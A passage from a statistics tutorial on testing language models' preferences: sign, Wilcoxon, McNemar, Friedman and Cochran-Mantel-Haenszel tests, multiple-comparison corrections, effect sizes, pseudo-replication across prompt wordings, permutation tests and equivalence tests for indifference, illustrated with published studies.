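The sign test gives a p-value of about 0.29 for the same data, because it is not unusual for a fair coin to land on the same side six or more times in eight tosses. The Wilcoxon test gives a smaller p-value because it also uses the sizes of the differences, and the two losses here are the two smallest differences. If 0.9 and 1.2 had been the negative differences instead, the Wilcoxon p-value would have been 0.74, while the sign test would still have given 0.29.

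This extra sensitivity depends on the assumption of symmetry. Suppose a model rates two options in 30 wordings. The first option scores three points higher in 15 of them and one point lower in the other 15. Each option wins half the wordings, so the sign test gives p = 1. But the first option's wins are larger, so they take the 15 highest ranks, and the Wilcoxon test gives p ≈ 0.017. Both results are correct, because the first option scores higher on average but doesn't win more often. The Wilcoxon test rejects symmetry around zero, which doesn't show that the model usually rates the first option higher. *KathaTrace* (2026), which tested people's preferences between AI-generated storyboards on a scale from −2 to +2, describes the null hypothesis as a median of zero, which is fair only if the differences are symmetric.

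Wilcoxon also assumes that steps on the scale are comparable, so that a change from 1 to 3 really is bigger than a change from 4 to 5. The sign test is therefore the safer default for showing that one option is chosen more often than another. Wilcoxon is worth using when the sizes of the differences are meaningful and not badly skewed. The sign-flip permutation test uses the sizes themselves instead of their ranks. Wilcoxon can also be used with forced choices, by subtracting the number of answers for C from the number for B in each wording. But if every wording splits 7 to 3 one way or the other, all the differences are the same size and Wilcoxon adds no information beyond the sign test.

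### A published example

Hauck and colleagues applied the Wilcoxon test to model outputs. They had a Qwen model answer 585 questions, in German, about the world of a German role-playing game, using passages retrieved from the game's books. The model answered every question under five settings: reasoning in German, English, French, or a language of its choice, and not reasoning at all. A larger Qwen model rated each answer from 1 to 5. Because the same questions were used in all five settings, the ratings were paired by question.

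Answers that followed German reasoning averaged 3.70, and those that followed French reasoning averaged 3.49. German reasoning led to higher scores on 182 questions, lower scores on 138, and ties on 265. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test gave p = 0.0027. A sign test on the same data gives about 0.016, so taking the sizes of the differences into account strengthened the evidence here too.

This is good evidence that the larger model gives higher ratings to answers that follow German reasoning, but weaker evidence that those answers are better. On a sample of 50 answers, the model's rating exactly matched a human's 66% of the time, and it tended to rate shorter answers higher. Arawjo warns researchers never to run tests on a model's raw ratings as a substitute for human ones, because a consistent bias in the ratings can produce a tiny p-value for a difference that people would not see. Raw ratings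 are the right data for studying what the rating model itself prefers.

### Ties

About 45% of the questions in that comparison were ties, and both tests drop ties, which can make a rare preference look like a general one. If one option wins 8 of 100 pairs and ties the other 92, the sign test gives p ≈ 0.008. The test correctly identifies the direction of the few differences, but readers also need the number of ties to judge how common those differences are. Hauck and colleagues print the win, tie and loss counts beside each p-value, which is a good model for other studies.

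### Yes-or-no answers

In some studies, researchers ask a model a separate yes-or-no question about each option. Suppose that in each of 50 scenarios, they ask the model whether it would accept task A and, in a separate prompt, whether it would accept task B. The model accepts both tasks in 30 scenarios, neither in 6, only A in 11 and only B in 3.

McNemar's test uses only the scenarios where the answers differ. The null hypothesis is that "only A" and "only B" are equally likely, which means that the model accepts both tasks at the same overall rate. If b and c are the two counts, the statistic is

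χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

and it approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. For 11 and 3 it is 64/14 ≈ 4.57, which gives p ≈ 0.033. The approximation is poor when b + c is small. The exact version is simply a sign test on the 14 differing scenarios, and it gives 0.057. A compromise called the mid-p version counts only half the probability of the exact result observed, and gives 0.035.

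Three versions of one test therefore give p-values on both sides of 0.05, so it is better to choose one before seeing the data. Arawjo recommends mid-p for small samples. In the simulations with yes-or-no data, the exact version was too cautious. It gave false positives only 1.0% of the time and detected 28% of real differences. Mid-p detected 33% and still gave false positives only 1.9% of the time.

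*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) applied McNemar's test to 17 models that answered the same prompts about Taiwan's sovereignty in Chinese and English. For each model, b was the number of prompts it passed only in Chinese, and c was the number it passed only in English.

In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) gave a model incomplete medical cases and let it make a diagnosis, ask for one more piece of information or defer to a doctor. In 105 cases where the model asked, it went on to make a diagnosis 67.6% of the time when given the information it had requested and 57.1% of the time when given a randomly chosen item instead. The exact McNemar test gave p = 0.052, but a confidence interval for the difference, calculated by another method, just excluded zero. Yang and Wu called the result inconclusive.

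They also used the Stuart-Maxwell test, which extends McNemar's to three or more kinds of answer. It would suit a study comparing how often two models answer "A", "B" and "no preference" to the same questions. But it compares only the overall share of each answer, so two models could disagree on many questions without the test detecting a difference.

### Three or more options

Wilcoxon compares two options at a time and, as *Unveiling Statistical Significance of Online Regression over Multiple Datasets* (2025) notes, doesn't extend naturally to more. The Friedman test does. It needs a rating or rank for every option in every wording. The options are ranked from 1 to k within each wording, and the ranks of each option j are added up over all n wordings to give a rank sum Rⱼ. The null hypothesis is that every ordering of the options is equally likely within a wording. The statistic is

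Q = [12 / (n k (k+1))] × Σⱼ Rⱼ² − 3n(k+1)

and it approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. The test assumes that the wordings are independent, but it doesn't need symmetry. With only two options it amounts to a sign test, so it also ignores how large the differences are.

A significant result shows only that some option tends to rank differently from the others. Suppose A ranks first in all 20 wordings, and B, C and D share the other places evenly. The rank sums are 20, 60, 60 and 60, which gives Q = 36 and a p-value below one in ten million, even though B, C and D do not differ. A researcher still has to test the pairs to build an ordering.

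### Choices in separate strata

Researchers sometimes test whether a model's choices change between two conditions, using data from several pairs of options. Suppose they want to know whether a model chooses creative tasks over routine ones more often when the prompt casts it as a novelist. They collect 20 independent answers for each of two pairs of tasks in each condition.

| Pair | Creative task chosen, novelist prompt | Creative task chosen, plain prompt |
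|---|---|---|
| Story or spreadsheet | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Poem or bug fix | 9 of 20 | 4 of 20 |

The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test keeps each pair in its own table, called a stratum, and then combines the evidence. As *Assessing covariate-adjusted risk differences in small-sample clinical trials* (2026) explains, the null hypothesis is that there is no effect in any stratum. The statistic is

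M² = [Σₖ (aₖ − Eₖ)]² / Σₖ Vₖ

For stratum k, aₖ is the number of creative choices with the novelist prompt. Eₖ is the number expected if the prompt made no difference, given the stratum's totals, and Vₖ is the variance of aₖ under the same assumption. The expected numbers are 16 and 6.5, and the variances are about 1.64 and 2.25. The statistic is (2 + 2.5)² / 3.89 ≈ 5.2, which gives p ≈ 0.023. Neither pair is significant by itself (p ≈ 0.12 and p ≈ 0.10).

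The test needs enough answers, and they must be independent. *Multiscale Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel Scanning for Conditional Dependency* (2026) cites a rule from Mantel and Fleiss that the test is accurate once the summed difference could exceed 5. Here it could reach 10.5. The test's main weakness is that opposite effects cancel out. If the novelist prompt had lowered the second pair from 9 to 4 instead of raising it from 4 to 9, the statistic would have been 0.06 and p about 0.8. The test works well for detecting a consistent shift. For example, *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare models' choices between countries across writing tasks.

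| Test | Data | Null hypothesis | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | A winner for each pair | Each option is equally likely to win | Number of wins |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank | A numerical difference for each pair | Differences are symmetric around zero | Smaller rank sum |
| McNemar | Two yes-or-no answers for each pair | The two kinds of disagreement are equally likely | (b − c)² / (b + c) |
| Friedman | Ranks of three or more options in each wording | All orderings are equally likely | Q, from the rank sums |
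| Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel | Choices under two conditions in several strata | The condition has no effect in any stratum | M², from the summed differences |
| Mann-Whitney | Two unpaired sets of ratings | Both sets have the same distribution | U, the number of comparisons won |

### Correcting for many comparisons

Comparing every pair of four tasks takes six tests, and each can give a false positive. If there were no real preferences and the six tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. The chance of at least one false positive in a set of tests is called the family-wise error rate.

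The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests. Holm's method gives the same protection and never rejects fewer null hypotheses, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni instead. With six tests, Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. In the four-task example, the p-values for the three comparisons involving A are well below their thresholds. The p-value for B against C is 0.0026, which is also below its threshold of 0.05/3 ≈ 0.017. The p-value for B against D is 0.50, which is above its threshold of 0.025, so the procedure stops there.

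Adjusted p-values express the same results in a form that can be compared directly with 0.05. They are about 0.00001 for A against each of the others, 0.008 for B against C, and 1 for B against D and C against D. The evidence supports A ≻ B, A ≻ C, A ≻ D and B ≻ C, but does not determine how D ranks against B or C.

The correction mattered more for Hauck and colleagues, who compared ten pairs of settings. Answers that followed English reasoning scored higher than those that followed French reasoning, with p = 0.019, but Holm's method raised this to 0.074. The advantage of German reasoning over French remained significant after correction, with p = 0.019.

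Arawjo recommends Shaffer's method, a refinement of Holm's, for fewer than 30 items. It uses the fact that if two of four options have different average scores, a third can't equal both. After the first rejection, at most three of the six null hypotheses can still be true, so the thresholds become less strict. This reasoning holds for ratings but not for separate forced choices, where a model could split evenly between B and D and between D and C and still favour B over C. Holm's method allows for this, so it is better for forced choices.

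With many options, controlling the family-wise error rate requires very small p-values. Fifty jokes make 1,225 pairs, so Holm's first threshold is 0.05/1,225, or about 0.00004. A sign test needs at least 16 wordings to get below that, even if the same option wins under every wording. With only four wordings, as in Chawla and colleagues' design, the smallest possible p-value is 0.125, which isn't significant even without a correction.

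The usual alternative is to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. The Benjamini-Hochberg method sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than its position times 0.05/m. That result and all those before it count as significant. With Hauck and colleagues' ten p-values, seven differences would be significant instead of the six under Holm's method, because the seventh p-value, 0.019 for English against French, is below 7 × 0.05/10 = 0.035. The method keeps the false discovery rate at or below 5% when the tests are independent or positively related.

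Controlling the false discovery rate is reasonable for screening many pairs. But if it yields 800 significant preferences, up to 40 of them could be expected to be wrong, and even a few wrong pairs can create a cycle. Holm's method is better for a short ordering in which every relation matters.

### How large is the difference?

A p-value depends on both the size of a difference and the amount of data, so it can't measure preference strength by itself. *DHP Benchmark* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses p-values to score models. The models rated 100 texts from each dataset and damaged versions of the same texts, and one-sided Wilcoxon tests compared the ratings. A one-sided test looks for a difference in one direction only, which is justified here because damage should not improve a text. The benchmark converts the p-values into scores, with p = 0.05 scoring 1 and p = 0.0025 scoring 2.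 These scores can compare models on the same 100 texts, but with 1,000 texts the same models would generally score higher without being any better at spotting damage.

An effect size measures how large the difference is. For forced choices, the simplest effect size is the share of answers that pick one option over the other. B beat C in 64% of answers and in 85% of wordings. Both figures are worth reporting, because the first shows how strongly the model favors B and the second shows how consistently it does so across wordings.

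For the Wilcoxon test, *KathaTrace* reports the rank-biserial correlation, (W⁺ − W⁻)/(W⁺ + W⁻), which runs from −1 to 1. For the two jokes, the correlation is 30/36 ≈ 0.83. *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL* (2026) divides the standardised statistic by √m, which gives 2.10/√8 ≈ 0.74. Researchers may write either one as r, so a study should name the formula it uses.

Cohen's d is the difference in means divided by a standard deviation, and the choice of standard deviation can change the result a great deal. The first joke's average lead is 0.49 points. Dividing by the standard deviation of the eight differences gives d ≈ 1.0, which is large by the usual convention, while dividing by the standard deviation of the ratings gives d ≈ 0.2, which only just counts as small. The lead is consistent across audiences but slight compared with how much the audiences differ.

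With enough data, even trivial differences become statistically significant. Elbouanani and colleagues collected 1.9 billion data points, but averaged them for each name before testing so that repeated prompts would not inflate the significance. They found that newer Qwen models were slightly more biased than older ones of the same size (p < 0.01), but the effect size was d = 0.054, and they treat anything below 0.2 as negligible.

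## When do these tests report preferences that are not there?

In the four-task example, the sign test for B against C counted 20 wordings and gave a p-value of 0.0026. B won 128 of the 200 individual answers, and a test that treated each answer as an independent coin toss would give a p-value of about 0.0001. This smaller p-value overstates the evidence because the extra observations are repeats of the same 20 questions.

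### Pseudo-replication

Biologists call this mistake pseudo-replication. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?*, give the example of a researcher who thinks that male mice have heavier brains than female mice. The researcher could get ten data points by weighing the brains of five males and five females, or by weighing the brains of one male and one female five times each, but the second set would only show whether one particular mouse has a heavier brain than the other. In a survey of 200 studies that treated animals and then examined their offspring, Lazic and colleagues found pseudo-replication in 46% and clearly correct replication in only 22%.

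Sampling one prompt repeatedly is like measuring one mouse repeatedly. A thousand answers measure the choice probability for that prompt to within about three percentage points, but they provide little evidence about other wordings. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025), a review of psychological research on language models, lists a version of this problem among the threats to validity: analysing 1,000 outputs from one model as if they came from 1,000 independent participants.

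Even a trivial change of wording can shift a model's answers by much more than the margin of error. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked Llama-3-8B "RA Fisher was a statistician. Was he great?" and collected 168,700 answers, of which 87.0% were "Yes". They collected as many answers to a version with "R.A." in place of "RA", and 94.8% were "Yes". (One description of the experiment also has the second question ending "Was he a great man?", so the dots may not be the only difference.) The gap of 7.8 points is nearly fifty times the margin of error for the first question, which is about 0.16 points. A large sample from one wording gives a precise estimate for that wording, but the estimate may not hold for others.

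Psychologists had the same problem with words. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) describes a thought experiment in which one researcher picks some nouns and verbs, tests a group of people on them, and finds a statistically significant difference in favour of nouns. Another researcher picks different words and finds a significant difference in favour of verbs. Each has tested many people but only one short list of words, so neither result applies to nouns and verbs in general. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark named this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy.

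### How much is a repeated answer worth?

The pooled p-value of 0.0001 ignores how the answers vary between wordings. If every wording splits 7 to 3 one way or the other, pooling does little harm, because the shares vary no more than they would by chance. The sign test gives a higher p-value here mainly because it reduces each wording to a win or a loss. But if the answers hardly vary within each wording, ten answers to the same wording contain barely more information than one, and the pooled p-value is still 0.0001.

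Survey statisticians measure this loss of information with the design effect. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the formula as

DEFF = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of answers per wording, and ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike the answers to the same wording are. ρ is 0 if the wording makes no difference and 1 if repeating a wording always produces the same answer. Dividing the total number of answers by DEFF gives the number of answers, each from a different wording, that would be equally informative.

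If ρ is 0.1, a choice probability that averages one half varies between wordings with a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points.

| Wordings | Answers per wording | Total answers | Equivalent independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 105 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 183 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 198 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 1,053 |

With 20 wordings, no number of replicates can provide more information than 200 independent answers. The variance of the overall share shows why. If τ² is the variance of the choice probability between wordings, s² is the average variance of a single answer within a wording, M is the number of wordings and R is the number of replicates, then

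Var = τ²/M + s²/(M × R)

More replicates shrink only the second term, while more wordings shrink both.

The simplest solution is to average the answers within each wording and test the averages, as *GYROval* recommends. Another is a mixed-effects model, which *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) describes as psychology's usual remedy for Clark's fallacy. For a choice between B and C, the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) of choosing B under wording j would be μ + wⱼ. The mixed-effects model treats each wⱼ as a random draw from a distribution with mean zero, so μ is the average log-odds across wordings in general, and its standard error includes the uncertainty from testing only a sample of them.

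### Comparing sneakers with sneakers

Averaging doesn't help if the result measures the wrong thing. Helm and Priebe (2026) showed this in a study of simulated market research, in which language models play customers and react to messages. Four Mistral-3 models and six Qwen-3 models each played 100 shoppers, who were defined by age, gender, occupation, income bracket and marital status. One, for example, was a 32-year-old married nurse with a medium income. The shoppers answered yes or no to 50 paraphrases of a message about buying sneakers, such as "I'd like to buy a pair of sneakers", and 25 about buying boots. Each model answered 20 times for every combination of shopper and paraphrase, which gave 150,000 answers per model.

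Helm and Priebe measured false positives by splitting the sneaker paraphrases into two sets and treating the sets as two different messages. There was no real difference between the sets, so a test with a threshold of 0.05 should have reported one in about 5% of samples. The sign test counted each persona once, as a win for whichever set received more yeses. The table shows how often the sign test and a permutation test gave false positives with five wordings per message and five replicates.

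| Model | Sign test, 10 personas | Sign test, 50 personas | Permutation test, 10 personas | Permutation test, 50 personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3B | 18% | 54% | 5% | 6% |
| Mistral 14B | 20% | 59% | 4% | 7% |
| Mistral Large | 2% | 44% | 2% | 5% |
| Qwen 8B | 28% | 71% | 2% | 3% |
| Qwen 14B | 32% | 68% | 5% | 6% |

A sign test that counts each persona once, regardless of the number of wordings and replicates, can still report a preference that isn't there, because all the personas saw the same wordings. If one set happened to contain phrases that attract more yeses, most of the personas would lean towards it. Suppose the wording gives every persona a 75% chance of favouring the first set. The test would then report a significant difference about 24% of the time with ten personas and about 94% of the time with 50. Adding personas measures this wording effect more precisely, so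 the false-positive rate approaches 100% as their number grows.

### Where the false positives come from

Helm and Priebe also offer a proof that the sign test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test are invalid when wordings affect different personas in similar ways. As printed, however, their statistical model gives both messages the same wording effects, which should not cause false positives. If a wording makes a persona more likely to say yes to both messages by the same amount, and the messages don't otherwise differ, the persona has the same probability of saying yes to each. Any difference between its answers is then sampling noise that is equally likely to go in either direction and is independent across personas, so both tests are valid.

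In the experiment, however, each message had its own paraphrases, so the wording effects don't cancel, and the leftover difference is the same for all personas. Helm and Priebe's estimates for Mistral 14B imply that, with five wordings per message, this difference has a standard deviation of about 0.67 in log-odds. A shift of that size would turn a 50% rate of yeses into 66%. The practical warning therefore still holds, but the proof has to use a model in which the two messages have separate wording effects.

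The warning applies less to forced choices, where both options appear in the same prompt, so a phrase that makes the model say yes more often is not a problem. But a wording can still favour one option, and it may do so for every persona, scenario or model that receives it. A sign test that counts wordings, as in the four-task example, avoids this problem.

### The permutation test

Helm and Priebe's alternative is a permutation test that treats the wording as the unit. In its sign-flip form, it works as follows.

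1. For each wording of each message, average the answers over all personas and replicates.
2. Pair each wording of the first message with a wording of the second and subtract one average from the other. This leaves one difference per pair of wordings.
3. Average the differences.
4. Flip the signs of the differences in every possible combination and recalculate the average each time. If the messages don't differ, each difference was equally likely to be positive or negative, so all these combinations were equally likely.
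5. The p-value is the share of combinations whose average is at least as far from zero as the real one.

For the eight pairs of joke ratings in the previous section, 10 of the 256 combinations are at least as extreme as the real data, which gives p ≈ 0.039, the same as in the Wilcoxon test. With 20 wordings there are more than a million combinations, so software usually tries a random selection of them. Cai, Kim and colleagues (2021), who use the same method in economics, point out in *On the Implementation of Approximate Randomization Tests in Linear Models* that the selection must include the original, unflipped data for the test to remain valid.

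In the sneaker comparisons, the permutation test gave false positives in at most 8% of samples for any model and setting. Each rate comes from only 200 samples, so 8% is not clearly different from the intended 5%.

### How many wordings are enough?

The test needs at least six wordings to reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level. Flipping every sign at once doesn't change how far the average is from zero, so five wordings give at most 16 distinct results, as *Combining Clusters for the Approximate Randomization Test* (2025) notes. Even if all five favour the same option, the two-sided p-value is 2/32 = 0.0625, which is why Cai and colleagues put the minimum at six. Six wordings give 2/64 ≈ 0.031, but only if all six agree. The four-task study compares six pairs, so it needs at least eight wordings to get below Holm's first threshold of about 0.0083.

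A test is consistent if its chance of detecting any real difference approaches 100% as the data grow. With five wordings, the two-sided sign-flip test is not consistent, however many personas and replicates a researcher adds. Using more than five wordings makes detection possible, but a fixed number still can't guarantee it, because some wordings may really favour the other option. The test can be consistent only if the number of wordings also grows.

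Helm and Priebe nevertheless report detecting differences with five wordings per message, in as many as 67% of samples for Qwen 14B. They therefore can't have used a two-sided test over all 32 combinations of signs. A one-sided test could have rejected the null hypothesis, since its smallest possible p-value is 1/32. So could a test that reshuffled the ten wordings between the two messages, since there are 252 ways to do that.

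The comparison of budgets is still useful. The table shows how often the permutation test detected the difference between sneakers and boots with ten personas. The last two columns are based on the same number of answers.

| Model | 5 wordings, 5 replicates | 5 wordings, 20 replicates | 20 wordings, 5 replicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3B | 11% | 14% | 42% |
| Mistral 14B | 47% | 52% | 85% |
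| Qwen 14B | 62% | 61% | 100% |
| Qwen 32B | 27% | 28% | 73% |

Quadrupling the replicates or adding personas barely helped. With 50 personas instead of ten, the figure for Mistral 14B in the first column rises only from 47% to 49%. Quadrupling the wordings made a large difference. Some of this gain may come from the coarse p-values that five wordings produce, but the variance formula predicts the same pattern. For a fixed number of queries, adding wordings is better than adding replicates. One replicate per wording is enough for this test, though researchers need at least two to tell variation between wordings from variation between replicates.

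New wordings help only if they are a fair sample of the ways someone might ask. One Mistral model wrote all of Helm and Priebe's paraphrases, and many are nearly identical, such as "I'm considering buying sneakers" and "I'm considering buying a pair of sneakers", which makes the sample of wordings look larger than it is. Others change the meaning, for example by asking for running shoes, which mixes real differences between products with differences in phrasing.

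The results also varied by model. Mistral 8B leaned towards sneakers and Qwen 8B towards boots. This reversal is not well established, because Qwen 8B's lean was so weak that the permutation test detected it in at most 20% of samples at any budget in the study. But neither family showed a regular relationship between a model's size and its lean, so a result from one model does not reliably predict the result from another.

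### Bouba beats kiki

Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study of forced choices in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*. They asked five models to choose between pairs of numbers, baby names and fictional cities, and looked for features that the winners shared. For each type of item, they arranged about 200 items in a random circle and paired each item with its neighbours, giving about 200 pairs. They presented every pair in both orders with 50 wordings of the question, for about 20,000 comparisons per model for each type.

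The larger number won 70–79% of the time, depending on the model. Names that were more popular for babies born in 2020 won 65–75% of comparisons, while those more popular in 1960 won only 34–42%. People match the made-up word "bouba" to round shapes and "kiki" to spiky ones. Names with a larger share of soft "bouba" sounds won 53–62% of the time, which was statistically significant for three of the five models.

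For these tests, Blumer and colleagues counted each pair once, using its win rate over all 100 comparisons. In one check, they put the numbers in a random order and let that order decide every comparison. The larger number won only 41% of the time in one such order. This is about 2.5 standard errors below one half over 200 pairs, which is unremarkable among dozens of features and several random orders. If they had counted all 20,000 comparisons separately, it would have been about 25 standard errors, and a random order would have looked like overwhelming evidence of a preference for small numbers.

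The resulting p-values are slightly less conservative than the paper says. Every item belongs to two pairs, so an item that the model strongly likes affects both. If a random ranking decides the winners, this makes the usual standard error about 10% too small for a feature such as the size of a number. That hardly matters for a 75% win rate but makes some difference near 60%. In another random order, the names with more "bouba" sounds won 58% of the time, so the preference in the paper's title is less certain than the one for larger numbers.

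Counting pairs supports a conclusion about other numbers or names judged with the same 50 wordings. It doesn't show what would happen with different wordings, because every pair received the same ones, as every persona did in the shoe study. Blumer and colleagues therefore also fitted a mixed-effects model with random effects for both wordings and pairs. Differences between wordings accounted for 1–20% of the variance in the results and differences between pairs for 3–42%, depending on the language model and the type of item.

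The wording of a question sometimes had an extreme effect. In an earlier version of the data, which compared every pair of numbers, one ranking matched all but 0.2% of the answers to "which one would you put first?" The best ranking found for "Which of the two numbers do you personally fancy?" failed to match a third of the answers. The first wording probably gave such consistent answers because the model was putting the numbers in numerical order. Researchers who used only this wording could collect thousands of consistent answers and mistake numerical order for a preference.

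### Choosing the unit of analysis

The unit of analysis is what a test counts as one observation, and different conclusions from the same data can require different units. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which studies models that become broadly harmful after narrow training, counts each evaluation prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one unit, so 195 prompt versions in one set become 75 units. This suits a conclusion about how a model responds to different questions, but for a conclusion about one question, such as whether a model prefers task B to task C, each paraphrase is a unit.

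For a conclusion about language models in general, the units are the models, and studies rarely include many. *GYROval* warns that common methods of correcting standard errors for grouped data work poorly with few groups. With 11–20 models, tests that should give false positives 5% of the time give them 8–12% of the time. An exact sign test over models avoids this problem, but it still assumes that the models are independent, which is doubtful for several versions from one company. If all the models receive the same few wordings, the test also has the same weakness as the sign test over personas.

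As a rule, the unit of analysis is whatever the conclusion generalises over. A thousand answers from one model to one prompt are a thousand observations of that prompt, but only one observation of how the model responds to different wordings and one of how language models behave. A study that generalises over both wordings and models needs a good sample of each, and collecting more answers to the same prompt can't make up for a shortage of either.

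## How are strong preference, partial preference and indifference told apart?

In the four-task example, the model chose B over C in 64% of its answers. The majority rule counts this as a strict preference for B. *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice* (Ok and Tserenjigmid, 2022) also studies a rule under which B and C are tied at 64%, because someone with a strict preference for B would choose it every time. Karnysheva and colleagues instead check whether the answer stays the same when the options swap places. Most authors write A ~ B for indifference, but *Preference Reasoning in Matching Procedures* (Hamadi and Kaci, 2019) uses it for incomparability.

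The rules differ because they assume different reasons why choices vary. Ok and Tserenjigmid consider people who are indifferent between the best options and pick one at random, people who can't compare the options, and people who have a favourite but occasionally try something else. Choosing one option 64% of the time is compatible with all three explanations, so a label such as "indifferent" means little unless the researcher states the criterion behind it.

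### Thresholds on the choice probability

The simplest criterion is a cut-off. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, use a family of cut-offs that the mathematician Peter Fishburn introduced in 1978. An option counts as acceptable if its choice probability is at least a fraction λ of the most popular option's, and two options tie if both are acceptable. If the more popular of two options has probability p, they tie when

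(1 − p)/p ≥ λ

The table applies this to the observed shares in the four-task example, ignoring sampling error.

| λ | Highest share that still counts as a tie | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D |
| 0.9 | 53% | A ≻ B ≻ C ~ D |
| 0.7 | 59% | A above the rest, B ≻ C, but B ~ D and C ~ D |
| 0.5 | 67% | A ≻ B ~ C ~ D |

Depending on the cut-off λ, the same answers give three different weak orders or, at λ = 0.7, a pattern that isn't a weak order. Ok and Tserenjigmid see no prior reason to favour any one value of λ, so they work with the whole range. A study that uses a single cut-off should at least check whether its ordering changes at nearby values.

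A test for strict preference has to allow for some stray answers. Ok and Tserenjigmid's 2022 paper gives the example of someone who chooses x over y 99% of the time. It is more plausible that this person strictly prefers x and occasionally makes a mistake than that they are indifferent and nearly always break the tie in favour of x. With language models, the softmax formula never gives any token a probability of zero, so a rule that required unanimity would make every pair tied. But the test can't allow too many stray answers because, as Ok and Tserenjigmid point out, there is no reason to treat frequent deviations as mistakes.

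### What makes a preference strong?

P-values can be a misleading guide to the strength of a preference. If a model picks A in 19 of 20 independent answers, the sign test gives p ≈ 0.00004. If it picks A in 5,100 of 10,000, p is about 0.046, and if it picks A in 51,000 of 100,000, p is below one in a billion. The last p-value is by far the smallest, even though the model picked A only 51% of the time.

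A strong preference therefore needs a large share of the answers as well as a small p-value, and the whole confidence interval for that share should be above the cut-off. In the four-task example, task A won 95–97% of the answers against each of the other three. If the answers are independent, the lowest of the three 95% confidence intervals starts at about 91%, so all three preferences would pass a 90% cut-off.

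A strong preference must also hold in every condition tested, and we can't check that from the totals. A beat B in all 20 wordings and lost only eight of 200 answers, but those eight losses could all come from two wordings where A won only 6 to 4. Such exceptions are hard to rule out with ten answers per wording. Even if A wins all ten, we can exclude only choice probabilities below about 0.74 at 95% confidence, and excluding everything below 0.90 takes 29 unanimous answers. Adding wordings is usually a better use of queries than adding replicates, but a claim about each wording needs replicates.

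B over C is a partial preference. The lean is statistically clear, since B won 17 of the 20 wordings, but C still received more than a third of the answers. A study should report whether a partial preference is a mild lean throughout or a strong one that appears only under some wordings. Knowing the wording may be enough to predict the next answer when the lean is strong but uneven, whereas a mild lean leaves the answer uncertain even then.

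### Why a non-significant result is not indifference

The model chose B 110 times and D 90 times, and the sign test over wordings gave p = 0.50. If the answers are independent, the 95% interval for the probability of choosing B runs from about 0.48 to 0.62. That range includes an even split but also a lean nearly as large as the one for B over C, so the result doesn't show that the model is indifferent.

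With small samples, it is easy to mistake a preference for indifference. Suppose a model picks A 80% of the time and a researcher collects ten answers. The sign test reaches significance only if at least nine answers agree, which would happen about 38% of the time. In the other 62%, a researcher who treated "not significant" as "indifferent" would report a tie. Collecting fewer answers would generally produce even more ties.

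Indifference needs a test of its own, and statisticians use equivalence tests for this purpose. The researcher first chooses a margin around one half within which a lean is too small to matter, such as 0.40 to 0.60. The null hypothesis is then that the choice probability lies *outside* the margin. Rejecting it takes two one-sided tests, one showing that the probability is above 0.40 and one showing that it is below 0.60. If each test uses a 5% threshold, this amounts to checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. For a share s of n independent answers, the interval is approximately

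s ± 1.645 × √(s(1 − s)/n)

For C against D, s is 0.515 and n is 200, so the interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.57. It lies inside the margin, which supports indifference. For B against D, the interval runs from about 0.49 to 0.61. This pair is undetermined because the interval includes 0.5, which rules out a clear difference, and extends past 0.60, which rules out clear equality. The table gives the results for all six pairs. Its intervals use Wilson's method, which is more accurate for shares near 100%.

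| Pair | Share for the first task | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 96% | 0.93 to 0.98 | Strong preference, if no wording is an exception |
| A over C | 95% | 0.92 to 0.97 | Strong preference, if no wording is an exception |
| A over D | 97% | 0.94 to 0.98 | Strong preference, if no wording is an exception |
| B over C | 64% | 0.58 to 0.69 | Partial preference |
| B over D | 55% | 0.49 to 0.61 | Undetermined |
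| C over D | 51.5% | 0.46 to 0.57 | Indifference |

A result can differ significantly from one half and still count as equivalent to it. The model that picked A in 5,100 of 10,000 answers has an interval of about 0.502 to 0.518, so its lean towards A is real but well inside the margin. In an ordering, it makes sense to treat such a pair as a tie and report the lean alongside it.

All these intervals assume that the 200 answers are independent, but answers to the same wording are usually correlated. With an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the 200 answers carry about as much information as 105 independent ones, and the interval for C against D widens to about 0.435 to 0.595, barely inside the margin. If the correlation is above about 0.13, the interval extends past the margin and the pair becomes undetermined. It is safer to calculate the share for each wording and base the interval on those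 20 shares.

The result also depends on the margin. With a margin of 0.45 to 0.55, C against D would be undetermined even if all the answers were independent. No statistical rule determines the right margin, so researchers should choose it before they see the data. Narrower margins require more answers. If a model splits exactly evenly, an 80% chance of confirming indifference requires about 210 independent answers with a margin of 0.40 to 0.60, and about 860 with a margin of 0.45 to 0.55.

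Finally, an average close to one half can hide strong but opposite choices. A model that always chose C in half the wordings and D in the other half would pass the equivalence test given enough wordings, even though its answer to each one is predictable. The same happens if a model always picks the option listed first.

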